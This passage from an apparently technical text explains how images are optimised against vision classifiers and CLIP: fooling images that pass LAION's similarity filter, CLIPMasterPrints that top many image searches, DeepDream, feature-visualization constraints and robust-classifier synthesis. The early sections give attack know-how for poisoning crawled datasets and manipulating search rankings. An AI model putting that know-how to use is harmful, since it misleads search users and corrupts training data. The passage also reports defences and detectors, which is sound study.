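Nguyen and colleagues warned that a background pattern might trick an image search engine into misjudging what a page was about. Embedding scores are now used to make such judgments on a large scale. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION collections as the most common open training data for models like CLIP. Their contents were themselves selected using CLIP. The largest, LAION-5B, started with 50 billion image-caption pairs, of which 5.85 billion remained after filtering (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024). The filter removed every English pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.28 (*LAION-5B*, 2022).

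SPOOK images made for a CLIP model of the same size as LAION's had an average similarity of 0.35, and a plain white canvas had 0.20. The comparison with LAION's threshold is rough, because different versions of CLIP can score on different scales, but it suggests that a speckled blank image with the caption "a photo of a Irish water spaniel" could pass a similar threshold if it reached the encoder intact. When Gupta and colleagues saved a sample of their CLIP images as JPEG files of ordinary quality, the share whose best match was the intended target fell from 93.8 to 14.1 per cent, and the average similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Cropping, blurring and resizing did similar damage. A pipeline that rescales or recompresses its images would therefore stop most SPOOK images, even if it wasn't designed to.

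The 94.1 per cent is the share of SPOOK images whose best match among 1,000 phrases was the intended one. Image search works in the other direction, taking one phrase and ranking many images. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) tested that direction in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They looked for a single image that would match many phrases, by raising its similarity to whichever phrase it currently matched worst. Their gradient-free version adjusted 3,136 numbers, which part of an image generator turned into a picture, and tried about 28 candidates in each of 50,000 rounds. One such image, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 97.9 per cent of the real validation photographs of those classes and 74 per cent of the photographs in the other 975, which it had not targeted.

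Anyone who added such an image to a collection could make it appear at or near the top of the results for many searches. Freiberger and colleagues point out that getting it into a collection may only require posting it where a crawler will find it. They suggest that people could use such images to hide results about censored subjects, advertise a product under its rivals' names or make a search engine useless.

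They also tried two defences. Images and captions occupy somewhat separate regions of CLIP's embedding space, and moving these regions closer together cut the image's success from 97.9 to 1.3 per cent, but a new search against the altered model raised it to 38.6 per cent. The second defence was a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time, though this was measured on images from a gradient-based version of the attack that starts from photographs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) instead scans a search index for items that rank high for suspiciously many queries.

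A SPOOK image aimed at a single phrase should be harder to catch that way, because it is unlikely to turn up under many queries. To detect these images, Gupta and colleagues suggest checking them with a second encoder, since they rarely work on any model but the one they were made for, or comparing them with the output of a captioning model. Recompressing every image would take even less computation. But their search did not require the specks to survive compression, and an attacker who compressed the image before each trial might find some that do.

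## DeepDream and the constraints that make the image recognisable

The searches so far mostly ended in speckle, scattered dots or repeated patterns, because little except the score guided them. In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and altered it to raise a classifier's score for "banana". This did not work very well on its own, but bananas appeared when they also required the image to have some of the statistics of a photograph, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. In a photograph, a yellow pixel usually has other yellow pixels around it.

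The same method produced dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They presented such pictures as a practical aid for checking whether a network has learned the essential features of an object. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size and colour don't matter.

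### Enhancing a layer instead of a class

The post also described a variant with no target class, which became known as DeepDream. It starts with a photograph and changes it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of the network already responds to.

If a is the list of the layer's activations, the score is half the sum of their squares, ½‖a‖². The derivative of this score with respect to each activation is the activation itself, so a unit with an activation of 6 has three times the influence of a unit at 2, and a unit at 0 has none. Backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute the gradient on the pixels, as in the ordinary loop.

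DeepDream amplifies only the units that the starting image already activates, so the result depends on that image, whereas a search for "banana" pushes every image towards bananas. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The result also depends on the layer chosen. Early layers respond to edges and their orientations, so they produce strokes and ornament, while later layers produce eyes, faces and whole animals.

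Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* contains the full procedure. It uses GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and by default a layer from the middle of the network:

```
sizes = the photo shrunk by 2.74, 1.96 and 1.4, then full size
detail = nothing
for each size, smallest first:
    enlarge detail to this size
    x = photo at this size + detail
    repeat 10 times:
        shift x by a random amount, up to 32 pixels each way
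        g = gradient of ½‖a‖² with respect to x
        x = x + 1.5 * g / (average magnitude of g)
        shift x back and clip it to the allowed range
    detail = x - photo at this size
return x
```

The notebook calls the sizes octaves. A unit in a middle layer responds to a patch with a fixed number of pixels. In a shrunken photograph that patch covers more of the scene, so the first patterns to form are large, and later octaves add finer detail. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for a newer software library, first runs the search at a single size and lists three faults in the result: noise, low resolution, and patterns that all have the same scale. Adding octaves addresses all three. The tutorial also simplifies the score to the average activation, which gives strong and weak units equal weight.

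The random shifts keep the search from building patterns that work only at one exact position. Dividing by the gradient's average magnitude fixes the size of each step, so pixel values change by an average of 1.5 out of 256 brightness levels. Athitsos, who also started from photographs, stopped as soon as the label changed, and his images still looked like the originals. DeepDream has no label to reach, so it runs all 40 steps, and the changes become easy to see.

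Finally, the notebook enlarges the central 95 per cent of the finished picture to fill the frame and runs the whole procedure again, repeating this 100 times. The hundredth frame covers an area that was about six pixels wide in the original 1,024-pixel photograph, so almost everything in it has come from the search. Mordvintsev and colleagues also started this process from random noise.

### Why animals appeared in the clouds

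The best-known pictures began as photographs of clouds. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, it activates some of the units that respond to birds, and the first step makes that part more birdlike. The units then respond more strongly, so the next step increases the resemblance further, until a detailed bird appears. The post's gallery includes a "Pig-Snail", a "Camel-Bird" and a "Dog-Fish".

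Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed the animals in DeepDream images to the training data, which they described as mostly images of animals. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, traces the many dogs to ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, since a network that has to tell so many breeds apart needs many units for snouts, ears and fur. Both accounts are supported by what happened when Google ran DeepDream on a GoogLeNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. The images contained arches, windows and buildings. The kind of network was the same, which suggests that the different training photographs changed the subject.

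The layer is also why the animals are odd mixtures. A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position in the image, and the DeepDream score adds up their squared responses, so an eye raises the score wherever it appears, even without a head around it.

### From released code to CLIP

In *DeepDream* (2015), a second post two weeks after the first, Mordvintsev and colleagues released their code in response to interest from programmers and artists. Users could supply their own image and choose the layer, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in, or use a different network. Mordvintsev and colleagues asked users to share the results under the tag #deepdream. Google archived the *deepdream* repository in December 2023.

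Some artists used the technique sparingly. Evans singles out the subtle changes in Ambrosi's series "Dreamscapes". He also describes a picture of meatballs that looks almost unchanged from a distance but is full of dog heads, scales and insect legs. He compares such pictures to caricature, which also evokes a great deal with small changes. He thinks people may make art by a similar process, shaping objects to stimulate the human visual system, though by reasoning and trial instead of gradients. He also says the pictures lack global coherence, emotional expressiveness and variety.

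Research returned to single targets with *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the constraints people had tried by strength. At the weak end, a search with no constraint produces adversarial patterns. At the strong end, picking real photographs from a data set shows what goes along with a high score but not what causes it. For their own pictures, they used constraints between these extremes, combining random transformations with a change in how the search represents the image. They ran the search for 2,560 steps.

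According to Fort and Whitaker, the release of CLIP in 2021 prompted many experiments in the open-source community. Most used CLIP to steer a trained image generator, as in VQGAN-CLIP, which a later section covers with other generative models. Experimenters soon found that random transformations made the results better and more stable. Whitaker had meanwhile been experimenting with images built from a stack of layers at different resolutions, and in 2025 he and Fort used such a stack to make pictures from CLIP without a generator.

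### Penalties, blurring and total variation

The simplest constraints act on pixel values. Three rows of six pixels show how they differ. Values are measured from mid-grey, so −1 is dark and 1 is light. The blur replaces each pixel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. For an end pixel, its own value stands in for the missing neighbour's.

| Row of pixels | Sum of squares | Total variation | After one blur |
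|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 6 | 10 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Edge: −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | −1, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Ramp: −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 2.8 | 2 | −0.9, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |

An L2 penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of squares from the score. It discourages extreme colours, but it can't tell speckle from an edge, since both cost 6. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) works out what the finished image must look like. If the search maximizes f(x) − (λ/2)‖x‖², then at a peak the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so

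∂f/∂x = λx.

The resulting image is a scaled copy of the score's gradient. For a linear classifier, that gradient is the target class's weight vector w, so x = w/λ. In the two-pixel classifier, whose first class has the weights (1, 0), climbing that class's logit with λ = 0.5 ends at (2, 0). If the weights look like noise, so does the image, which is why the penalty alone is not enough to make it recognisable.

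Nguyen and colleagues applied the penalty by shrinking the image at every step, so that x becomes (1 − γ)x + ηg, where g is the gradient and η the step size. The image stops changing when γx = ηg, so γ/η takes the place of λ. Halving the step size therefore doubles the penalty if γ stays the same. For their clearer pictures, they reduced the step size and strengthened the blur, so the constraints shaped those pictures more than one might guess from the settings.

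Blurring the image after each step reduces speckle, and in the table a single blur removes nearly all of it. But blurring also softens the edge, so over hundreds of steps the updates that raise the score have to keep restoring edges that the blur weakens. Nguyen and colleagues used a very slight blur, with a radius of 0.3 pixels, and in some runs also set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero at each step. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty that gets heavier for finer detail. A bilateral filter, which Tyka tried in 2016, preserves edges better because it averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour.

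Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced it to this field in 2015. In the table, speckle has five times the total variation of the edge. A sharp edge has no more than a gradual ramp, so penalising total variation doesn't require edges to be soft. The penalty favours flat areas of colour. Fur, grass and gravel consist of many small differences, so a strong penalty removes them along with the noise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used a strong penalty, running 100 steps to reduce total variation for every step that raised the score.

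All of these penalties are still used. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combined L2, total variation and random transformations to show what a network's internal features respond to. For a "golf ball" feature, circles emerged from the noise first, then dimpled balls. That network only had to distinguish ten classes, which is much easier than distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000.

### Random transformations

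Another approach leaves the image alone and asks more of the score. Before each step, the program moves, rotates or resizes the image at random, and then computes the gradient for the altered copy. Over many steps the search climbs the average score across all these copies:

maximize E[f(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation. Speckle that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect if the image moves by a pixel. Its gradients from different shifts tend to cancel, while those for a large shape add up.

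In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding. They found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a constraint on fine detail.

Transformations lose less detail than blurring, because a sharp edge that moves by a few pixels stays sharp. But they do little to prevent repetition. A picture with six dog heads still has six after a shift, so the average score doesn't favour one whole dog. Deeper networks also need more and larger transformations, and sometimes these don't help at all. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard recipe fails on modern networks,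 however many transformations one adds.

### Changing what the search adjusts

The other half of the standard recipe is a change of variables. Any image is a sum of waves. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, the number of cycles that fit across the picture. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that each carries equal energy in typical photographs, then had the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They treated colour in a similar way, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training set.

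Suppose the search adjusts a number z for each wave, and the image contains that wave with strength z/f. The gradient for z is then 1/f times the gradient for the wave itself, and changing z by some amount changes the image by only 1/f of it. The two factors multiply to 1/f². With plain gradient ascent and equally steep gradients, a wave of 10 cycles grows a hundredth as fast as a wave of one cycle. (Olah and colleagues used Adam, an update rule that evens out the step sizes, which makes the ratio nearer a tenth.)

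This scheme can still produce any image, including speckle, because every image is a sum of waves, and each image scores the same as before. The scheme changes only the path of the search, so that broad shapes form early and fine patterns build up slowly. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. When they ran it for exponentially more steps, the pictures kept improving, which suggested that the search had not converged.

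Fel and colleagues made ten such pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The pictures had far more energy in fine detail than photographs do, which was not the case for older networks such as VGG. Their remedy, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average across ImageNet and adjusts only the phase, which is where the wave's crests fall. They chose this because experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the strengths halves the number of values to adjust, and the only other things the method needs are random cropping and noise. The drawback is that every picture must have the average photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, whether it shows a clear sky or a chain-link fence.

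*VITAL* compared these methods on ResNet-50. It measured how often ResNet-50 assigned a finished picture to its target class, and how often CLIP did. For reference, it also tested CLIP on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

| Images | Network picks the target (%) | CLIP picks the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled waves (Olah and colleagues) | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
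| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 |

The first two figures for the network are surprisingly low, given that both searches climb the target's logit. *VITAL* attributes this to irrelevant features in the pictures that mislead the network. Rival classes' logits may also have risen with the target's, a problem the hartebeest and the impala illustrate. VITAL's developers ran all the tests themselves, and Fel and colleagues had reported much better results for MACO on the measures they chose. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a natural mix of frequencies is enough to make an image recognisable.

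### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker's method from 2025, builds the picture from layers of different sizes. The smallest is a single pixel, the largest is 224 by 224 pixels, and the program enlarges each one to full size before adding them up:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r enlarge(P_r)),

where P_r is the layer with r × r pixels and the tanh again keeps pixel values in range. The search adjusts all the layers at once. If it uses every size from 1 to 224, that makes 11.3 million numbers for a picture that consists of 150,528.

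Describing the image with more numbers than it needs helps because coarse layers add up the gradients of many pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels and one colour, with a shared number s and separate numbers u and v, so that the pixels are s + u and s + v. If the gradient on the pixels is (1, 1), a step of size 1 raises u and v by 1 each and s by 2, so the image changes by (3, 3). If the gradient is (1, −1), the two parts cancel in s, and the image changes by only (1, −1). The shared number therefore triples changes that neighbours have in common but does not amplify speckle. With 50,176 pixels and many layers, the advantage of broad shapes is much greater. As with scaled waves, this affects only the path the optimisation takes, since the largest layer can hold any picture by itself, including the speckle.

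The target is a phrase, and the score is CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the image. Each of the 100 steps goes as follows:

1. Add up the layers into a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, larger than the final picture so that there is room to shift it.
2. Make 32 copies, each shifted at random by up to 56 pixels in either direction, cropped to 224 by 224, and covered with random noise.
3. Run the copies through three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two open versions trained on other data, and average the gradients.
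4. Change all the layers by 0.2 times the result.

At the end, the program keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. The run takes seconds on one graphics processor. Fort and Whitaker found that the second and third CLIP models improved the pictures only slightly. Some other CLIP models made very poor pictures, and they could not identify why.

The target phrase is usually combined with other phrases, which also constrain the image, but through CLIP itself. CLIP can recognise written words, so a search may raise the score by writing the target's name in the picture. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, −0.3 or −0.6. They also gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to prevent several scenes from piling up, and for many pictures they gave phrases about rendering and lighting a positive weight.

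The results include a volcanic eruption in Iceland, Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that are flawed but easy to identify. The method can also fill in a missing part of a picture or start from the embedding of a photograph instead of a phrase. It recovers the photograph's main elements and style from the embedding's 512 numbers, but not the details. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has since adapted the method to a vision-language model, starting from neutral grey and using layers no smaller than 8 by 8.

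The evidence that the layers matter is a row of three pictures. Adjusting pixels directly gives noise. Using shifts, added noise and three models gives some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the layers then gives a natural-looking image. Fort and Whitaker write that neither the layers nor the random changes are sufficient alone. This is a reasonable demonstration, but it rests on a few selected images, and they report no FID and no ratings by people who didn't know the phrase. They acknowledge that quality varies between runs and phrases, and that they have no full theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

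They report one measurement, of how the power in a picture varies with frequency. In photographs, the power of a wave (its strength squared) falls off as about 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the power. The picture they analysed follows the same rule. This confirms that speckle doesn't dominate it, but is only weak evidence that it shows anything. The layers themselves favour coarse patterns, which partly accounts for the falling curve. The measurement also ignores phase, and scrambling the phases of a photograph destroys the scene without changing the power at any frequency.

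### How much of the picture comes from the classifier

Hand-made constraints contain no information about particular classes. The rule that neighbouring pixels should be correlated is the same for bananas and dumbbells, and the stack of layers is the same for Iceland and Brazil's flag. If the target changes and the constraint stays fixed, any change of subject must come from the classifier. The Inceptionism post rightly describes this as surprising, because, as Evans notes, a network could tell zebras from horses by the stripes without encoding anything else about how either looks.

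The constraint determines whether the image is recognisable. SPOOK's specks and Fort and Whitaker's landscapes both match their phrases under CLIP, but they look different because each search was allowed to change the image in a different way. The classifier and the constraint have different roles, like p(y|x) and p(x) in Bayes' rule, so their contributions can't be divided into percentages.

The constraint affects what one can learn from such a picture, because the search finds what raises the score most only among images that someone considered natural enough. *I know it when I see it* (2017) argues that the constraint is therefore an interpretation, added before anyone looks at the result. *Diagnostic Visualization* warns that a constraint chosen without regard to its effects can distort the diagnosis. A separate essay, also called *Feature Visualization*, adds that researchers adjust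 their procedures until the pictures look right to them instead of committing to a method in advance. A recognizable picture is then partly a product of those adjustments.

The problem grows when the constraint draws on photographs. MACO uses only an average over photographs of all classes, but VITAL matches the network's activations to those from real photographs of the target class, so information about the class comes from outside the classifier's score. VITAL's 66.6 per cent with CLIP, close to the figure for real photographs, shows that its images are good. In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of these images were also closer to the class name than their descriptions of images from rival methods. But neither result measures how much of a goldfish the classifier's score alone could have produced.

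The starting image also affects the result. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* started searches from real photographs and from blends of two. For one kind of fish, the result was either a fisherman against water and sky or a fish on grass, depending on the start, and hardly ever a mixture. A single picture can therefore make what the network responds to seem narrower than it is. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture showed the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they generated several pictures and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

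Later work has questioned whether the pictures explain much. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) cite findings that synthetic images help people understand a network little more than photographs that strongly activate it, and that convolutional networks process the two kinds of image differently. If so, a generated picture is best treated as a hypothesis to test on photographs. For example, the arms in the dumbbell pictures probably came from the network, since the constraint contained no information about arms, but that doesn't establish that the network needs them to recognise a dumbbell. One could test this by covering the arms in photographs of weightlifters and measuring how far the "dumbbell" score drops, but the Inceptionism post does not report such a test.

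## Choosing a classifier whose gradients show the class

Constraining the image limits what a search can do with a classifier's gradients, but it doesn't change the gradients. The alternative is to choose a classifier whose gradients already lead towards pictures that people recognise. Such classifiers came out of security research. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend networks against adversarial examples, but it also changes what the networks' gradients look like.

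### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low, where the loss L(x, y; θ) is minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct label y. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each photograph within a small distance ε:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is a search over pixels with the weights fixed, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images that the search finds. Programs usually approximate the inner search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few gradient steps and shrinks the total change δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps and an ε of 3 for its ImageNet network. A change of length 3 spread evenly over 150,528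 pixel values shifts each by about two of the 256 brightness levels, which people don't notice. A classifier trained this way is called robust.

A small example shows why this removes ways of raising the score with barely visible changes. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs have two pixels, with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The first pixel is white for cats and black for dogs in nine photographs out of ten, and the reverse in the tenth. The second is always 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, a difference of about five brightness levels. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way ends up relying on the second pixel alone, with a very large weight, because that pixel always matches the class. A search for "cat" can then make the classifier nearly certain by brightening the second pixel very slightly, which leaves the picture grey.

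If the inner search can change each pixel by up to 0.05, it can turn a cat's second pixel into a dog's. The best weight for that pixel is then zero, so the classifier has to use the first pixel. A search for "cat" must now turn the first pixel white, which raises the confidence to only about 90 per cent. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent with the ordinary classifier to 90 per cent with the robust one.

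In a deep network, adversarial training also makes the logits less steep. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that, under idealised conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the steepest slope of the logits. If no logit can rise by more than g per unit of distance, then raising one by 10 requires moving the image a distance of at least 10/g. The paper estimates that using seven inner steps makes each weight update take nearly six times as much computation.

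### Perceptually aligned gradients

When a classifier's gradients are smaller, an image has to change more to reach a high score, but that doesn't explain why the changes should make it look like the class. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when following them changes an image in ways that make sense to people. For example, following an aligned gradient for "zebra" would add stripes to a horse, while following an ordinary one would add speckle.

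Santurkar and colleagues attribute the alignment to robust training, which prevents the classifier from relying on features too faint to see. A large change in its output therefore requires a visible change in the image. This explains the size of the changes but not their content, because strong speckle is visible too.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for why some classifiers' gradients show the class. Photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all images, called the data manifold. Moving along the sheet turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds noise such as speckle. The paper calls a model off-manifold robust if its output changes less for moves off the sheet than for moves along it. Because the gradient points in the direction of fastest change, the gradient of such a model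 must lie close to the sheet. If the slope along the sheet is ten times the slope off it, the gradient is within six degrees of the sheet.

Srinivas and Bordt proved that an ideal classifier, one that gives each label its true probability, has aligned gradients. They also found aligned gradients in networks trained adversarially, with a penalty on large gradients, or by averaging over random noise. They distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness. More robustness is not always better, because a classifier that hardly reacts to any change can't tell the classes apart.

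Conversely, training a network directly for aligned gradients can make it more robust, according to a finding cited by Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*.

### Pictures from a network that is right 45 per cent of the time

Santurkar and colleagues generated images using robust classifiers, without a penalty, blurring or random transformations. The classifiers were standard ResNet-50s with default settings, apart from the adversarial training.

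Each search needs a different start, or the results would all be alike. They averaged the photographs of a class, measured how its pixel values vary together, and drew random starting images, or seeds, from a Gaussian distribution with that average and that variation. For ImageNet they did this on photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, then enlarged the seeds again. The results are blurry patches of colour. From a seed x₀, PGD then looked for

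x = argmin L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ 40,

in 60 steps of length 1. Minimising this loss is the same as climbing the target's log-probability, a score that had done worse than the logit in earlier searches on bare pixels. A radius of 40 allows an average change of about 26 brightness levels per value, some 13 times the radius used in training.

Santurkar and colleagues' published samples, picked at random, are recognisable across many ImageNet classes, although the network that made them labels only 45 per cent of photographs correctly. The classifier that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013 got about 60 per cent right but produced only faint class images, so accuracy does not explain why the later samples are recognisable.

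The seeds supply some of a class's usual colours and layout, so not everything in these samples comes from the classifier. But with an easier set of nine animal classes, the same kind of search turned photographs of one animal into pictures resembling another, even though the starting photographs didn't supply the target class's colours and layout. Santurkar and colleagues also used this kind of search to fill in missing parts of photographs and to turn hand-drawn sketches into realistic images of animals.

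One classifier, trained to tell horses from zebras, failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. This time, the training limited the change to each pixel value (the L∞ norm) instead of the total length of the change (L2). The classifier seemed to have associated "horse" with blue sky. An aligned gradient shows which features a classifier relies on, and these can be in the background.

Santurkar and colleagues compared ImageNet samples from their robust classifier with those of BigGAN, then the leading generator. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell its images from real ones. The robust classifier had the better Inception Score, 259.0 against 233.1, but a much worse FID, 36.0 against 7.4. They explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other classifiers too.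 The Inception network therefore labels the samples confidently, which raises their Inception Score (a later section covers this metric's flaws). GANs train specifically to fool a discriminator, which favours a low FID. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, BigGAN had the better Inception Score too, 9.22 against 7.5.

### Storing p(x) in the logits

In the toy classifier for cats, chickens and dogs, adding 10 to all three logits left the confidences unchanged. Training on labels alone therefore leaves the overall level of the logits free. The joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this level to record how probable the image is:

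p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z, and so p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k) / Z,

where Z is a constant that is the same for every image and too hard to compute. With logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the sum of the exponentials is 13.1. Adding 10 to each logit makes the image about 22,000 times as probable without changing any confidence. The model's "energy" for an image is minus the logarithm of this sum, so probable images have low energy.

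For such a model, the target's logit is clearly a better choice than its log-probability. Since log p(x, c) = z_c − log Z, climbing the logit climbs log p(c|x) + log p(x), the sum in Bayes' rule. One can write the same formula for an ordinary classifier, but its training doesn't tie the level of the logits to real photographs.

JEM's training raises p(x) for photographs and lowers it for images that the model generates by taking noisy gradient steps from static. The training often failed, partly because the energies could grow without limit, and neither JEM nor its direct successors got beyond 32-by-32-pixel images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared JEM with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial changes shifted an image's energy by 10.18 on average in an ordinary classifier, 5.93 in JEM and 1.46 in an adversarially trained network. But JEM gave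 generated and real images more similar energies than adversarial training did. The two methods correct different faults, which is a good reason to combine them.

### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, the conference version of their preprint, combine the two in a method called Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). Its objective is a sum of two losses. One is the adversarial training loss. The other treats the network as a detector of real photographs: if S is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, the probability that an image is real is S/(1 + S). Each training step does three things:

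1. It finds the worst small change to a labelled photograph and trains the network to label the result correctly.
2. It takes an unrelated photograph, picks a class at random, and climbs that class's logit for up to T steps, with no limit on how far the image may move.
3. It trains the network to rate the result as fake and an untouched training photograph as real.

The second step is the kind of search that produces fooling images. The third is the remedy Lewis recommended in 1988, training on bad creations as counterexamples. Nguyen and colleagues' version of this remedy failed on digits, but they trained each network on a fixed collection of old fooling images. DAT uses the network's current weights to make new counterexamples at every update. If the network starts giving high scores to a new kind of speckle, the search can find it and the next update penalises it.

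In theory, the method learns which images are possible but not how common they are. At the ideal solution, S equals 1 for every real photograph, whether the scene is common or rare. In practice, the samples vary because the starting images vary.

To generate a picture, Yin and colleagues start from a photograph whose labels include no ImageNet class and change it in gradient steps of a fixed length to raise the target class's logit. For ConvNeXt-L, the network with the best FID, they use 36 steps of length 8. Their conference slides note that traces of the starting photograph can remain in the background. The table gives their results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. "Under attack" means after the strongest change of length 3 or less that a standard set of attacks could find.

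| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50, DAT (T = 30) | 55.96 | 37.14 | 5.28 |
| WRN-50-4, adversarial training | 71.25 | 45.86 | 37.33 |
| WRN-50-4, DAT (T = 65) | 58.78 | 40.74 | 4.94 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | 78.25 | 33.38 | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DAT (T = 110) | 75.78 | 56.40 | 3.29 |

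An FID of 3.29 matches VAR-d16, a dedicated generator from 2024 (3.30), and beats a guided latent diffusion model from 2022 (3.60). Larger generators do better, with the best in the comparison at 1.73. Yin and colleagues chose the number of steps and the saved version of each network by FID, which makes their results look somewhat better. The FIDs for plain adversarial training also come from the best number of steps, so the comparison within the table is fair in that respect.

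For the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, the best number of steps was zero. Its FID of 44.46 belongs to the unrelated starting photographs, and every search that the researchers tried from them made the result worse. Yet this network is far more accurate than the one Santurkar and colleagues used. Part of the reason may be that its training limited the change to each pixel value, which tends to give grainier pictures. That can't be the main reason, because DAT with the same kind of limit reached an FID of 4.11. Robust training alone is therefore no guarantee of a good picture, and more accurate networks can do worse. (The large gain in ConvNeXt-L's accuracy under attack mostly reflects a switch to training against the kind of attack used in the test.)

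DAT also reduced accuracy, by 9 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 12 for WRN-50-4. Longer searches in training gave better pictures but worse classification. On ImageNet, the networks also became badly overconfident, which made their confidence a worse guide to whether a label was right. For WRN-50-4, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 34.7 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy was small. JEM had an accuracy of 92.9 per cent, or 40.5 per cent under attack, and an FID of 38.4. DAT with T = 40 had an accuracy of 91.92 per cent, or 75.75 per cent under attack, and an FID of 9.12. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that starts from random noise in both training and generation. It was about as accurate and robust, and its FID was 11.98, compared with 7.57 for the best version that starts from photographs. Its samples are recognisable members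 of their classes, made from noise using only the classifier's gradients, although the training had changed what those gradients mean.

### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers sort images the way people do, as the recognisable pictures might suggest. They used images on which robust classifiers disagree.

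One experiment compared four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers in pairs. For each image, an evolutionary search adjusted BigGAN's inputs until one classifier was confident of one class, such as "lion", and the other was confident of a different one, such as "race car". BigGAN kept the images object-like. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

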